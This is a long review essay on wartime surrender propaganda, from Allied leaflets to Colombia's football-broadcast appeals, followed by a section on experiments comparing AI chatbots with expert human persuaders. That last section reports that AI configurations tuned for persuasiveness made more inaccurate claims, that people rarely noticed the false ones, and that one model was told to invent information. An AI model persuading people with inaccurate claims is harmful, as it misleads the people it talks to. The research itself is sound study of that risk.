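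Such promises worked mainly when units were breaking up. While a unit held together, a soldier's comrades gave him protection and a reason to stay. Once he had lost them, he cared mostly about staying alive and needed to know how to surrender without getting shot. During the advance to the Rhine, the loudspeaker team of the American Fourth Armored Division reported capturing more than 500 prisoners in four days. The Allies had less success dropping leaflets on larger units that were cut off, because these units were usually in better order and a leaflet could not arrange a ceasefire.

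The Allies also advised soldiers to hide in cellars until the front had passed. This became a popular way to surrender, probably because a man who waited in a cellar did not have to think of himself as a deserter.

### Trust in Hitler

Murray Gurfein and Janowitz analysed monthly opinion polls of German prisoners in *Trends in Wehrmacht Morale* (1946). Shils and Janowitz reported that more than 60% of prisoners expressed confidence in Hitler in all but two of the samples taken from the Normandy landings in June 1944 until January 1945. Yet in seven of eight polls from the same period, well over half thought Germany could not defeat the Allies in France. Prisoners who admitted the war was lost often said Hitler must have a good reason for continuing it.

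Prisoners' confidence in Hitler fell to about 30% only when the German army began to disintegrate. In March 1945, when just a tenth of prisoners thought Germany had any chance, a third still trusted him. If leaflets had been wearing down that loyalty, trust should have declined through the autumn, when millions were dropped, but it seems to have fallen only as the army broke up.

These polls count somewhat against the claim that politics hardly mattered. Shils and Janowitz treat devotion to Hitler as the main exception to that claim, and accept that it helped to prolong German resistance. A blog post, *Ideological Motivations of German Soldiers, from “Trends in Wehrmacht Morale”*, uses Gurfein and Janowitz's report to argue that most soldiers were ideologically committed to the end. The polls alone cannot settle this, because some older soldiers who disliked the Nazi system trusted Hitler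 for giving them work in the 1930s, and it is debatable whether that counts as ideology.

### What prisoners can tell us

Suppose 1,000 soldiers hold a stretch of front and 700 of them see a leaflet. Later, 100 soldiers surrender, 70 of whom had seen the leaflet, and 900 fight on, 630 of whom had seen it. The rate is 70% in both groups, so the leaflet made no difference. Interrogators could still mistake the 70% among their prisoners for a sign of success, because they never meet the 900 who fought on and can't compare the two rates.

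Prisoners also depend on their captors for food and safety, so they have good reason to praise the captors' leaflets and play down their own Nazism. And the Allies dropped leaflets where they were attacking, so if many Germans surrendered there, the cause may have been artillery, hunger or encirclement. Even a safe-conduct pass in a prisoner's pocket is weak evidence that it persuaded him to surrender, since he might have carried it as insurance while intending to fight.

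These problems weaken some findings more than others. Men who surrendered were probably less loyal than those who fought on, and prisoners who wanted to please would have understated their trust in Hitler, so trust among soldiers was probably even higher than the polls suggest. Few prisoners said that leaflets had led them to surrender, even though they had reason to exaggerate the leaflets' effect. But some deserters may have understated it out of shame, preferring to say that they had no choice.

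The decline in trust is harder to interpret because some of the change between polls may have come from a change in who was fighting. In *First-Hand Report on the German Soldier*, Denny (1945) wrote in The New York Times that February that Germany was drafting boys, old men and the sick.

Secret recordings avoid the problem of prisoners trying to please an interrogator. The British and Americans bugged thousands of prisoners, and the historian Sönke Neitzel later used the transcripts to study how soldiers thought, according to LSE's *Understanding World War II through the eyes of German soldiers*. But the recordings still cover only captured soldiers, and none of them had fought only on the Eastern Front (Shaplin 2012, a blog extract from *Soldaten*, Neitzel's book with Harald Welzer).

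### Comradeship or ideology?

That gap matters because most German troops spent most of the war fighting the Soviet Union. Bartov (1991), in *Hitler's Army*, argues that the army became Hitler's mainly there. In his view, losses in Russia were so heavy that small groups of comrades seldom survived long enough to hold the army together. He attributes its endurance largely to Nazi beliefs about a racial and political enemy, backed by savage discipline. The historian Stephen Fritz agrees that ordinary soldiers carried strong ideological beliefs into the war, especially in Russia.

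Bartov is right that interviews in France cannot explain what happened outside Moscow, but his claim that comradeship broke down is less secure. According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, heavy losses in the winter of 1941–42 damaged the bonds within companies of the 253rd Infantry Division but did not destroy them. Recruits and men returning from hospital soon restored them. From 1943, many of the recruits were young men steeped in Nazism, so comradeship may have helped to spread ideology. Neitzel (2013) also doubts that comradeship and ideology are easy to separate, since men fought for both their country and their comrades, and Germans had idealised comradeship long before Hitler.

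Discipline complicates both explanations. The German army executed about 15,000 of its own men, and fear of execution could keep a soldier at his post whatever he believed.

Barber and Miller (2019), in *Propaganda and Combat Motivation*, tested the effect of ideology by comparing each soldier's combat record with an estimate of how much Nazi radio he could have heard. Soldiers who could have heard more were more likely to win medals for bravery, even after they adjusted for the men's social background, features of their home districts such as urbanisation, and rough measures of how much combat they saw.

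This is better evidence than any prisoner interview, because it includes men who never surrendered and does not rely on what anyone told an interrogator. But Barber and Miller know only who could have listened, not who did, and officers may have been more willing to decorate men who sounded like good Nazis. If the result holds, it counts against the view that ideology hardly affected how hard soldiers fought. It does not show that Allied leaflets worked better than Shils and Janowitz thought, because persuasion was much easier for a regime that had broadcast to its own people for years, with no legal competition, than for an enemy dropping leaflets.

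### Persuading American recruits

The American army worried that its recruits did not know why they were fighting. Cardwell (1991) explains in *Film and Motivation* that the recruits had grown up during the Depression and the bitter arguments over whether to stay out of foreign wars. The army had the Hollywood director Frank Capra make seven films for them, called *Why We Fight*.

Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield tested several of the films and published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). They worked in the army's Experimental Section, which studied both indoctrination and technical training, according to the Social Science Research Council. Some units watched a film and others did not. About a week later, the men filled in anonymous questionnaires, which the researchers presented as a general survey so that the men would not connect the questions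 with the film.

The film *The Battle of Britain* taught soldiers a lot about the air war of 1940. Nearly four-fifths of the men who had seen it knew that German bombers had failed to destroy British planes on the ground because the British had scattered them around their airfields, compared with about a fifth of the men who had not seen it. Opinions about the battle changed less, and more general attitudes to Britain and the war hardly changed. The film had no clear effect on willingness to fight. In both groups, about two in five men said they would rather serve overseas than at home.

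These were randomised comparisons, nearly everyone paid attention, and the message came from the men's own side, so weak exposure and distrust of the enemy cannot explain the result. But the men had already heard years of war news, so the experiment measured the effect of one more film. Learning how the Royal Air Force survived also gives a recruit in Texas no obvious reason to want to go overseas.

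When the researchers questioned other men nine weeks after the film, much of the factual knowledge was gone, but some opinions had moved further in the film's direction than they had after a few days. Hovland and his colleagues called this delayed change a sleeper effect and suggested that people may forget a source they distrust but remember its message.

In early 1945, the same team found a much larger change of opinion in an experiment that Schramm's collection also reprints. Soldiers heard a radio talk arguing that the war against Japan would last a long time after Germany's defeat. The share who expected it to last more than a year and a half rose from 37% to 59%, while opinion in a comparison group barely changed. The question did not bear on anyone's loyalties, and few soldiers could have known much about Japan's reserves.

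Half of the men who heard the talk got a two-sided version, which also mentioned arguments for a short war. On average, the two versions worked equally well. Among men who had expected a short war, the share who lengthened their estimates exceeded the share who shortened them by 48 percentage points after the two-sided talk and 36 after the one-sided talk. Men who already expected a long war responded more to the one-sided version. A broadcaster addressing both groups has to choose one version for everybody.

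## When have later appeals to surrender or defect worked?

Since 1945, appeals to surrender or defect seem to have worked mostly on fighters who already had reasons to leave. In the two best-measured campaigns, both aimed at guerrillas, broadcasts account for roughly one in fourteen recorded defections in one and one in seven in the other. Leaflet campaigns in larger wars may have done better or worse. Officials counted the leaflets and the prisoners but couldn't tell how many men would have given up anyway.

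An appeal can weaken a soldier's loyalty until he no longer wants to fight for his side, or it can make surrender less risky for a soldier who already wants to stop. Most of the successes look like the second kind, although the messages that worked in Colombia also appealed to rebels' feelings about their families.

### Vietnam

South Vietnam's government adopted the Chieu Hoi ("Open Arms") programme in 1963, with American money and at the urging of American and British advisers. The programme offered amnesty to people who left the Viet Cong, the Communist guerrillas. Chandler's *Chieu Hoi Surrender Programs* traces the idea to British and Philippine campaigns against insurgents in the 1950s. Aircraft dropped leaflets on areas the guerrillas controlled, and Vietnamese propagandists in helicopters spoke to villagers through loudspeakers.

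The programme recorded almost 160,000 deserters, but they handed in only 11,200 weapons, about one for every 14 people. Charlie Company's *Chieu Hoi Program*, a short online history, calls the results meagre. The shortage of weapons suggests that many of the deserters had never been fighters, though a guerrilla slipping away at night might have left his rifle behind, and porters and messengers may not have had one. Still, an amnesty gives people who never fought a reason to register, and officials who want to report success have little reason to turn them away.

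In *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale*, RAND researchers Carrier and Thomson (1966) studied why people defected from the Viet Cong. They used interviews with former members and the personnel cards of more than a thousand who defected in 1965 and 1966. This sample is far larger than those in most wartime studies of German prisoners, but it too leaves out everyone who stayed.

Chandler also includes what appears to be a Communist report on the programme. According to the report, Chieu Hoi and increased military operations had together lowered the morale of "some ideologically backward men", who listened to enemy radio and kept enemy leaflets in their pockets. The Communists had no reason to praise American propaganda, so this is decent evidence that the propaganda reached its audience and worried their commanders. But the report does not separate the effect of the leaflets from that of the fighting.

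### The Gulf War of 1991

The American-led coalition dropped 29 million leaflets during the six-week war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, according to the University of Leeds. It also ran a radio station, Voice of the Gulf, and sent loudspeaker teams forward with the troops. Under the leaflets' instructions, a soldier who wanted to surrender was to take the magazine out of his rifle and carry the rifle over his left shoulder.

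The Independent reports that 87,000 Iraqis surrendered, and that captured officers said another 153,000 had deserted before the ground war began. If the officers were right, nearly two-thirds of the men who gave up deserted before coalition troops arrived whom they could surrender to. Instructions for surrendering can't explain those desertions, though warnings of air attack might.

The number of leaflets dropped is a poor measure of their effect. NATO dropped 103 million during the 1999 Kosovo conflict, but Serbian soldiers had no NATO ground troops to surrender to.

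Bombing is the obvious alternative explanation for the Iraqi surrenders. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before its ground attack and cut many units off from food and water, so these soldiers had reason to surrender even without leaflets. A U.S. Air Force history argues that the bombs and leaflets worked together. American forces often warned Iraqi troops before bombing them, which gave the troops reason to believe later warnings.

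That is plausible, because soldiers could check the message against what happened, which voters can seldom do with a campaign advertisement. However, the Air Force was judging its own work. Hosmer's *Psychological Effects of U.S. Air Operations in Four Wars, 1941-1991*, a RAND study that the Air Force also commissioned, drew on interrogations of prisoners from Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf. To find the separate effect of leaflets, researchers would need units that suffered similar bombing and hunger but received no leaflets.

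### Afghanistan

American forces dropped 80 million leaflets on Afghanistan between October 2001 and March 2002. According to the Air Force history, many of their messages threatened to destroy Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters unless they surrendered or abandoned their positions, and prompt air strikes carried out the threats.

American propagandists later had the harder job of winning over the Afghan population during a long war. Munoz (2012), in *U.S. Military Information Operations in Afghanistan*, reviewed the first nine years of this effort for the Marine Corps. RAND's *U.S. Military's Efforts to Influence Afghan Population Have Grown Less Effective* (2012), which summarises his findings, reports that many Afghans saw their government as weak and corrupt, and doubted it could protect them from Taliban revenge once foreign troops had gone.

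Better wording could not have solved that problem. An Afghan who preferred the government might still refuse to help it, because the Americans could not credibly promise to stay. The Taliban's return to power in 2021 suggests that such people judged the danger well.

Munoz also found a gap between the military's doctrine and what its units did in the field. He recommended working through respected local people, who might encourage villagers to report roadside bombs and Taliban activity. He also proposed testing messages on focus groups beforehand and surveying the audience afterwards. Herz's leaflet team had done something similar with German prisoners in 1944, yet RAND still had to recommend it. The review is an informed expert's judgement and doesn't estimate how many fighters the messages brought in.

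### Football and the FARC

The strongest evidence comes from Colombia's appeals to the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army. In 2003, the government started a programme that let any rebel surrender at a government building and receive protection, education and money, but few came at first. From January 2005, the defence ministry put short messages into radio and television broadcasts of the national football team's matches, which many rebels followed.

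Until the end of 2009, the messages were about family. One told the guerrilla that his mother was waiting at home. In 2010, the government's advertising agency switched to cheerful messages about national unity. In one, a soldier pointed to an empty seat beside him and invited the guerrilla to watch the football.

In *Peacefully Demobilizing Rebels*, Aparicio, Jetter and Parsons (2023) tested the campaign with daily records of 16,172 individual surrenders across all 1,122 Colombian municipalities between 2003 and 2016. Football authorities set the match dates, so the day after a match should otherwise resemble other days in the same week. Surrenders did not rise after the 33 matches played before the messages began, which suggests that the matches themselves did not make desertion easier, for example by distracting the guards.

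Once the messages aired, an average of 8.6 rebels gave up on the day after a match, compared with about 3.2 on a typical day. After adjusting for place, week and day of the week, Aparicio and colleagues estimate that the messages led 7.6 more rebels to give up per match. Almost all of the increase came within two days.

They ran two further checks. Rebels usually had free time in the early evening, so matches that kicked off between 4pm and 6pm should have reached more of them. Surrenders rose by 8.3 after those matches and 6.5 after the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The second check used rain, which can weaken broadcast signals. Where it rained during an early-evening match, fewer rebels surrendered the next day, while rain on days without a match made almost no difference.

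The rain test is weaker than it looks, and the timing of the surge is much better evidence. Rain interferes with satellite and microwave links far more than with AM radio, and one FARC commander said he followed the football on AM. The test also depends on rebels having surrendered near where they had been listening, but nearly a fifth of surrenders took place in Bogotá, the capital.

### How many rebels, and which messages?

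Aparicio and colleagues calculate that the messages led about 1,137 rebels to leave, or 7% of the total. This estimate is probably too high. Before the campaign, surrenders fell by an estimated 2.6 on the day after a match, and the increase of 7.6 per match is measured from that low point. Compared with ordinary days during the campaign, surrenders rose by only about five per match, or roughly 700 rebels in total. The larger total is right if matches without messages really did reduce surrenders, but the evidence for that comes from just 33 matches.

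The type of message seems to have mattered a great deal. Surrenders rose by about nine after matches with family messages but hardly changed after matches with national-unity messages. Both campaigns urged rebels to use the same programme, so the invitation alone was apparently not enough to raise surrenders much.

But the two campaigns ran in different years. By 2010, the rebels who were easiest to persuade may already have left, and from 2012 peace talks gave the others a reason to wait. Rebels who saw the unity advertisements could also have been hearing family messages elsewhere, because family appeals continued. PRI (2013) describes a later campaign in which mothers recorded appeals to their sons under the slogan "Before you were a guerrilla, you were my son." In an earlier campaign, the government sent messages from rebels' families down rivers in glowing balls.

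Aparicio and colleagues also found that the surge followed defeats, especially unexpected ones. When family messages accompanied a surprise defeat, about 35 extra rebels gave up, while victories brought no increase. They suggest sadness made rebels more open to thoughts of home. But the period included only 26 unexpected defeats, so a few unusual days could have produced much of this result.

To test the idea elsewhere, they looked at family holidays such as Mother's Day and used unusually cold weather as a stand-in for sadness. Surrenders rose by about seven nationally when a holiday coincided with unusually cold weather, but holidays alone had no effect. Cold weather is a crude measure of a rebel's mood, and it could also prompt surrenders by making life in a jungle camp more miserable.

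Military pressure could explain much of the FARC's decline, but not a surge on the day after a match. Vice's *How Radio Changed the Course of a 50-Year Civil War* describes one area where the army set up its own radio station while also introducing raids, tanks and controls on buying food. In a before-and-after comparison there, the radio's apparent effect would include the effects of those other measures.

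### Calling abducted fighters home

The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group from northern Uganda, was notorious for abducting children and making them fight. Many of its members had therefore never chosen to join, but the group killed people it suspected of disloyalty. Some also feared going home because the LRA had forced them to kill relatives and neighbours.

From 2008, the United Nations and aid groups expanded local radio stations to broadcast appeals to these fighters across central Africa. In some, parents promised to forgive them, and former fighters described being safe and free. Others explained the amnesty and where to surrender. One station, Radio Zereda, began with a car battery and the frame of an umbrella, and by 2011 it could reach almost 200 km.

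Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, measured the effect using chance differences in reception caused by hills that block the signal, as the Rwandan radio study did. They divided the region into squares about 14 km across and compared how events in each square changed as it received more or fewer minutes of these broadcasts. According to the American Economic Association's *Rebel radio* (2020), they attribute 297 of 2,073 returnees (about 14%) to the messages and estimate that the broadcasts prevented 1,151 deaths.

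These totals depend on the method. An earlier version of the study, *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2017), credited the broadcasts with 520 returnees and at least 2,222 fewer deaths. Both versions found more defections and less violence, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The earlier version also reports that small amounts of messaging had almost no effect. In areas that received more than an hour of messaging a day, the number of returnees rose by 6% and deaths fell by about 15%. Looting rose by nearly 10%, mainly of food, probably because the shrinking group was struggling to feed itself.

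Armand and colleagues also surveyed former fighters in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Two-thirds had heard the messages themselves, and almost all the rest had heard about them from others. 67% said the broadcasts had influenced their decision to return, nearly five times the share of returnees that the published study attributes to the broadcasts. Both figures can be right, because a broadcast may influence someone who would have escaped anyway. But an army that judged its leaflets by interviewing deserters could badly overestimate what they had achieved.

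The study can't show whether the family appeals or the practical instructions did the work, because stations nearly always broadcast them together.

### Ukraine's surrender line

Ukraine's military intelligence opened the "I Want to Live" hotline for Russian soldiers in September 2022, three days before Vladimir Putin announced a partial mobilisation. Soldiers or their relatives can phone or send a Telegram message, and the operators promise treatment in line with the Geneva Conventions. A project spokesman told Averchuk, a reporter for the news agency EFE, that callers wanted to stay alive but couldn't get out of the army on their own. Many called before they reached Ukraine, because commanders often restricted their phones and movements once they arrived.

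The I Want to Live hotline can arrange a surrender, which a leaflet can't do. The Public's *In Kupiansk, three Russian soldiers surrendered via the chatbot* reports the project's account of three men cut off without proper supplies. According to the project, its staff contacted a Ukrainian brigade, which guided the men safely to its positions. Ukrainska Pravda's *More than 220 Russians surrendered via I Want to Live hotline* (2024) reports that a Russian lieutenant helped 11 men under his command surrender through the hotline.

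Surrenders through the hotline appear to have been rare in its first 15 months. UNN's *More than 220 Russian servicemen surrendered by calling the hotline* gives official figures of just over 220 surrenders and more than 26,000 calls by December 2023. That is fewer than one surrender for every hundred calls, though relatives made some of the calls and some soldiers may have called several times.

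Press reports have sometimes confused the number of people who contacted the hotline with the number who surrendered. The Kyiv Independent's *Nearly 10,000 Russian soldiers surrender via I Want to Live hotline* carries a correction saying that nearly 10,000 people had contacted the line and that nobody knew how many of them had surrendered.

The project also publishes figures for all Russian prisoners, which are easy to mistake for its own results. ArmyInform's *On average 60 to 90 Russian servicemen surrender every week* (2025) reports more than 10,000 prisoners since the full-scale invasion began, with a peak of 350 a week in August 2024. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian project says every seventh search request for missing Russian soldier* (2026) notes that Ukraine attacked Russia's Kursk region that month and Russia sent young conscripts there. The offensive explains the peak better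 than the hotline does. All the hotline figures come from one side in the war, and even if they are accurate, some of the 220 might have found another way to surrender.

### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A week later, President Trump wrote that he would accept no deal except "unconditional surrender", and promised Iran a great future if it gave in (Simkins, 2026, *No deal with Iran except ‘unconditional surrender,’ Trump says*). He was addressing a state, so whether its leaders gave in would be weak evidence of how soldiers respond to appeals. A soldier deciding whether to surrender needs to know what will happen to him. The Allies also demanded unconditional surrender from Germany, but their leaflets promised individual soldiers good treatment.

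### Who is close to leaving?

Aparicio and colleagues offer a simple model that helps to separate loyalty from risk. A rebel leaves on a day when:

β × F > R + L

R is what staying with the group is worth to him, and L is what he would lose and the danger he would face by leaving. F is what he expects from life with his family, and β is how strongly he feels drawn to that life on a given day. An appeal that changes his loyalty lowers R, while a believable promise of safety lowers L. A message from his mother might raise β.

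A hypothetical rebel who has lost most of his faith in the cause has R at 50, L at 40 and F at 60, so he leaves only if β exceeds 1.5. If β varies from day to day around an average of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3, he has about a 1% chance of leaving on any one day. If a safe route out cuts L from 40 to 10, β has to exceed only 1, and his chance rises to about 25%. A committed comrade with R at 150 has almost no chance of leaving, with or without the safe route.

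This would explain why surrender leaflets had little effect on German units that were holding together and worked better on men who had lost their comrades. It also fits the speed of the response in Colombia, since a rebel who reaches a government office the day after a football match had probably been thinking about defecting for some time.

The failure of the unity messages shows that telling rebels about a way out is not always enough. By 2010, the programme was seven years old and most rebels had presumably heard of it, so they may have learned nothing new from another invitation. The family messages could have informed rebels as well as moved them. A rebel who hears that his mother is waiting learns that he has somewhere to go and someone who will take him in, which makes leaving less risky and home more attractive.

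None of these campaigns measured whether the people who left had changed their politics. A guerrilla can go home to his mother and still think the government is corrupt, just as a German soldier could surrender and still trust Hitler.

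## Does AI persuade better than people once someone is talking to it?

In written conversations with paid participants, AI systems change opinions more than skilled people do. They have outperformed tournament winners, champion debaters and professional canvassers, usually by 4 to 6 points on a 100-point scale. Their advantage seems to come mostly from how much they can write in a few minutes, and it disappears when researchers slow them to human speed. Nearly all of the change in opinion fades within a year, although a little of AI's effect remains.

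These are survey experiments, and most report shifts on a 0–100 scale of agreement, not votes.

### AI against expert persuaders

The most demanding test is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers published their analysis plans beforehand and ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, exchanged text messages with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Software randomly assigned each person to an AI or a human, and nobody told them which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A typical persuasive conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes.

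The AI systems were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue from facts and evidence. Their first opponents were 132 ordinary people recruited online. To find better opponents, the researchers held a three-week, four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth.

They also recruited 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues for everyone, spent an average of eight hours on paid research and held about five practice conversations. Like the tournament winners, they competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned a bonus based on how well they did relative to the AI. The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

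| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters moved people nearly twice as far as the ordinary recruits did, so skill matters. But AI shifted opinion by about 13 points, and even its smallest lead in the table has an interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points.

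An average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. The best was a debater at 9.9 points, 4 points behind AI. They adjusted each estimate towards the average for the person's group, which is sensible when most people held only a couple of dozen conversations or fewer. But the adjustment also makes an exceptional persuader harder to spot. Without it, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, and chance could have produced about 16.

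AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was larger among people who had initially disagreed with the proposal. Of those initial opponents, 48% ended up supporting the proposal after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Klapper would have called this change conversion, which he thought was rare.

AI also persuades better than campaign videos. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 Americans in two experiments. In the first, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share who thought undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with AI raised it by 20.3. Because of a fault, participants assigned the other video, which argued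 against a higher minimum wage, saw a blank page. The researchers therefore used an estimate from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples, which gave 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for AI. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and xAI's Grok was generally the least.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, with an older model, had found no clear difference between a chatbot and a video. Better models are one explanation for the change. But a conversation of seven exchanges takes much longer than a one-minute video, so comparing them is a weaker test of skill than the contest with debaters.

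### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

For their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

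The coached debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer, with 54% more factual claims, but they were only 1.0 point more persuasive than before (interval −0.5 to 2.5). AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. The 6.0 figure is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment. On these numbers, about half of the drop came from AI doing slightly worse the second time.

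Slowing the AI and shortening its messages worked much better. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. For some conversations, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each message and told it to write about as much as a debater would. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI at full speed beat the slowed version by 4.2 points.

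AI does not seem to argue better than a well-prepared debater who has the same time and space, but its advantage is having far more of both. Based on average lengths, an unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,900 words in a conversation, while a coached debater wrote fewer than 300.

People cannot escape that limit in a text chat, though the experiment made it somewhat tighter than necessary. Participants could not paste in text, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign office with a file of prepared answers might do better. People also talk much faster than they type, and nobody has repeated the experiment with spoken conversations.

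### Does the number of claims explain AI's lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's lead to *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable statements a persuader makes in one conversation. The AI made about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between humans and AI. Slowing the AI also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points. Their ratings of enjoyment and of how well the AI understood them fell about half as much.

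The idea comes from a larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions to find out what makes an AI persuasive. The table shows the main results, with baselines that the researchers added in the *Science* version.

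| Change to the AI | Shift without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Persuasion training, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The persuasion training that worked used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. With this method, a small open model was as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect on persuasiveness.

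How a company trains its models can matter more than their size. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed were equally large differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Personalisation, a prominent public worry about AI, never added more than a point by any method. The methods used facts such as a person's age, party and reasons for their opinion, so a richer profile might still help.

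In the *Levers* experiments, reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and talking to the model instead moved them 3.6 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear benefit from interaction, but the *Levers* result is more convincing because it comes from a far larger sample.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies for making an AI persuasive. Instructing it to use facts was the most persuasive and produced the most claims. Instructions modelled on deep canvassing did worse than simply telling the AI to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions of the AI they tested.

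But none of these experiments varied only the number of claims. An AI told to use more facts may also write longer messages, sound more confident or organise its argument differently. Even if claims do cause persuasion, it is unclear how. Each one might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims.

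The result of the contest with the debaters is awkward for the theory. The coached debaters' rise of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that they made fewer than five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12, yet the two were equally persuasive. If persuasion depended only on the number of claims, the slowed AI should have won. The interval doesn't rule out an AI lead of about a point, but it is also possible that each claim is more persuasive when a person makes it.

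Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, came closer to a direct test. During the 2025 Canadian election, they told some chatbots to argue without facts or evidence. The chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, raised the share of people who intended to vote for him by 9.8 percentage points without this instruction and by about 3 with it. The instruction made no clear difference to voting intentions when the chatbot supported his opponent, Mark Carney, and neither did a similar instruction in Poland.

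The chatbots in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* were less persuasive when told not to use facts, but it is hard to tell whether this was because they lacked facts or because the instruction made their writing worse. In the paper's peer review file, a reviewer called the instruction "extremely lobotomizing" because it also banned rationality and critical thinking. The researchers replied that the chatbots still produced sensible arguments built on stories and metaphors. Their sample outputs support this, but one compares the economy to both a garden and a ship within a few sentences.

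Chen and colleagues present the strongest evidence against a general rule that relying on information makes AI more persuasive. They used the same instruction to rely on information as the *Levers* experiments, and on average it did not change how persuasive the models were. It made Claude somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Conversations that relied heavily on sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with much larger shifts, though an AI may make such suggestions mostly to people it has already persuaded.

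These findings do not refute the claim-density explanation, because Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the evidence was rather than counting claims. GPT-5 may well have made plenty of claims without the instruction. Still, telling a model to use more facts evidently does not reliably make it more persuasive. There is good evidence that the volume of material matters, since slowing the AI removed its lead, but much weaker evidence that the factual claims are what persuades people.

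### Persuasion and accuracy

Across the *Levers* experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the chatbots' 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional human fact-checkers. But the changes that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. Of the two versions of GPT-4o, the more persuasive was also about 13 percentage points less accurate.

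Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

David Rand, a senior author of both the *Levers* study and the one by Lin and colleagues, told Scientific American, in *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, that a chatbot runs out of accurate evidence and starts "grasping at straws". If so, the errors are a side effect of making so many claims. An experiment within the project supports him, since a model told to invent information made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

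The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is not inevitable. Among open models given the same training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points without making the models less persuasive.

In the contest with human experts, however, people who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned something just as often from false claims as from true ones. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the humans and others were far less accurate, so persuasive AI could leave people better or worse informed than the humans it replaces would.

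### Can AI change votes for president?

People's views on ten British policy proposals are easier to change than their choice in a presidential race, so Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans in late August and early September 2024 and randomly assigned each to a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that after three rounds of messages about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their national elections in 2025, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

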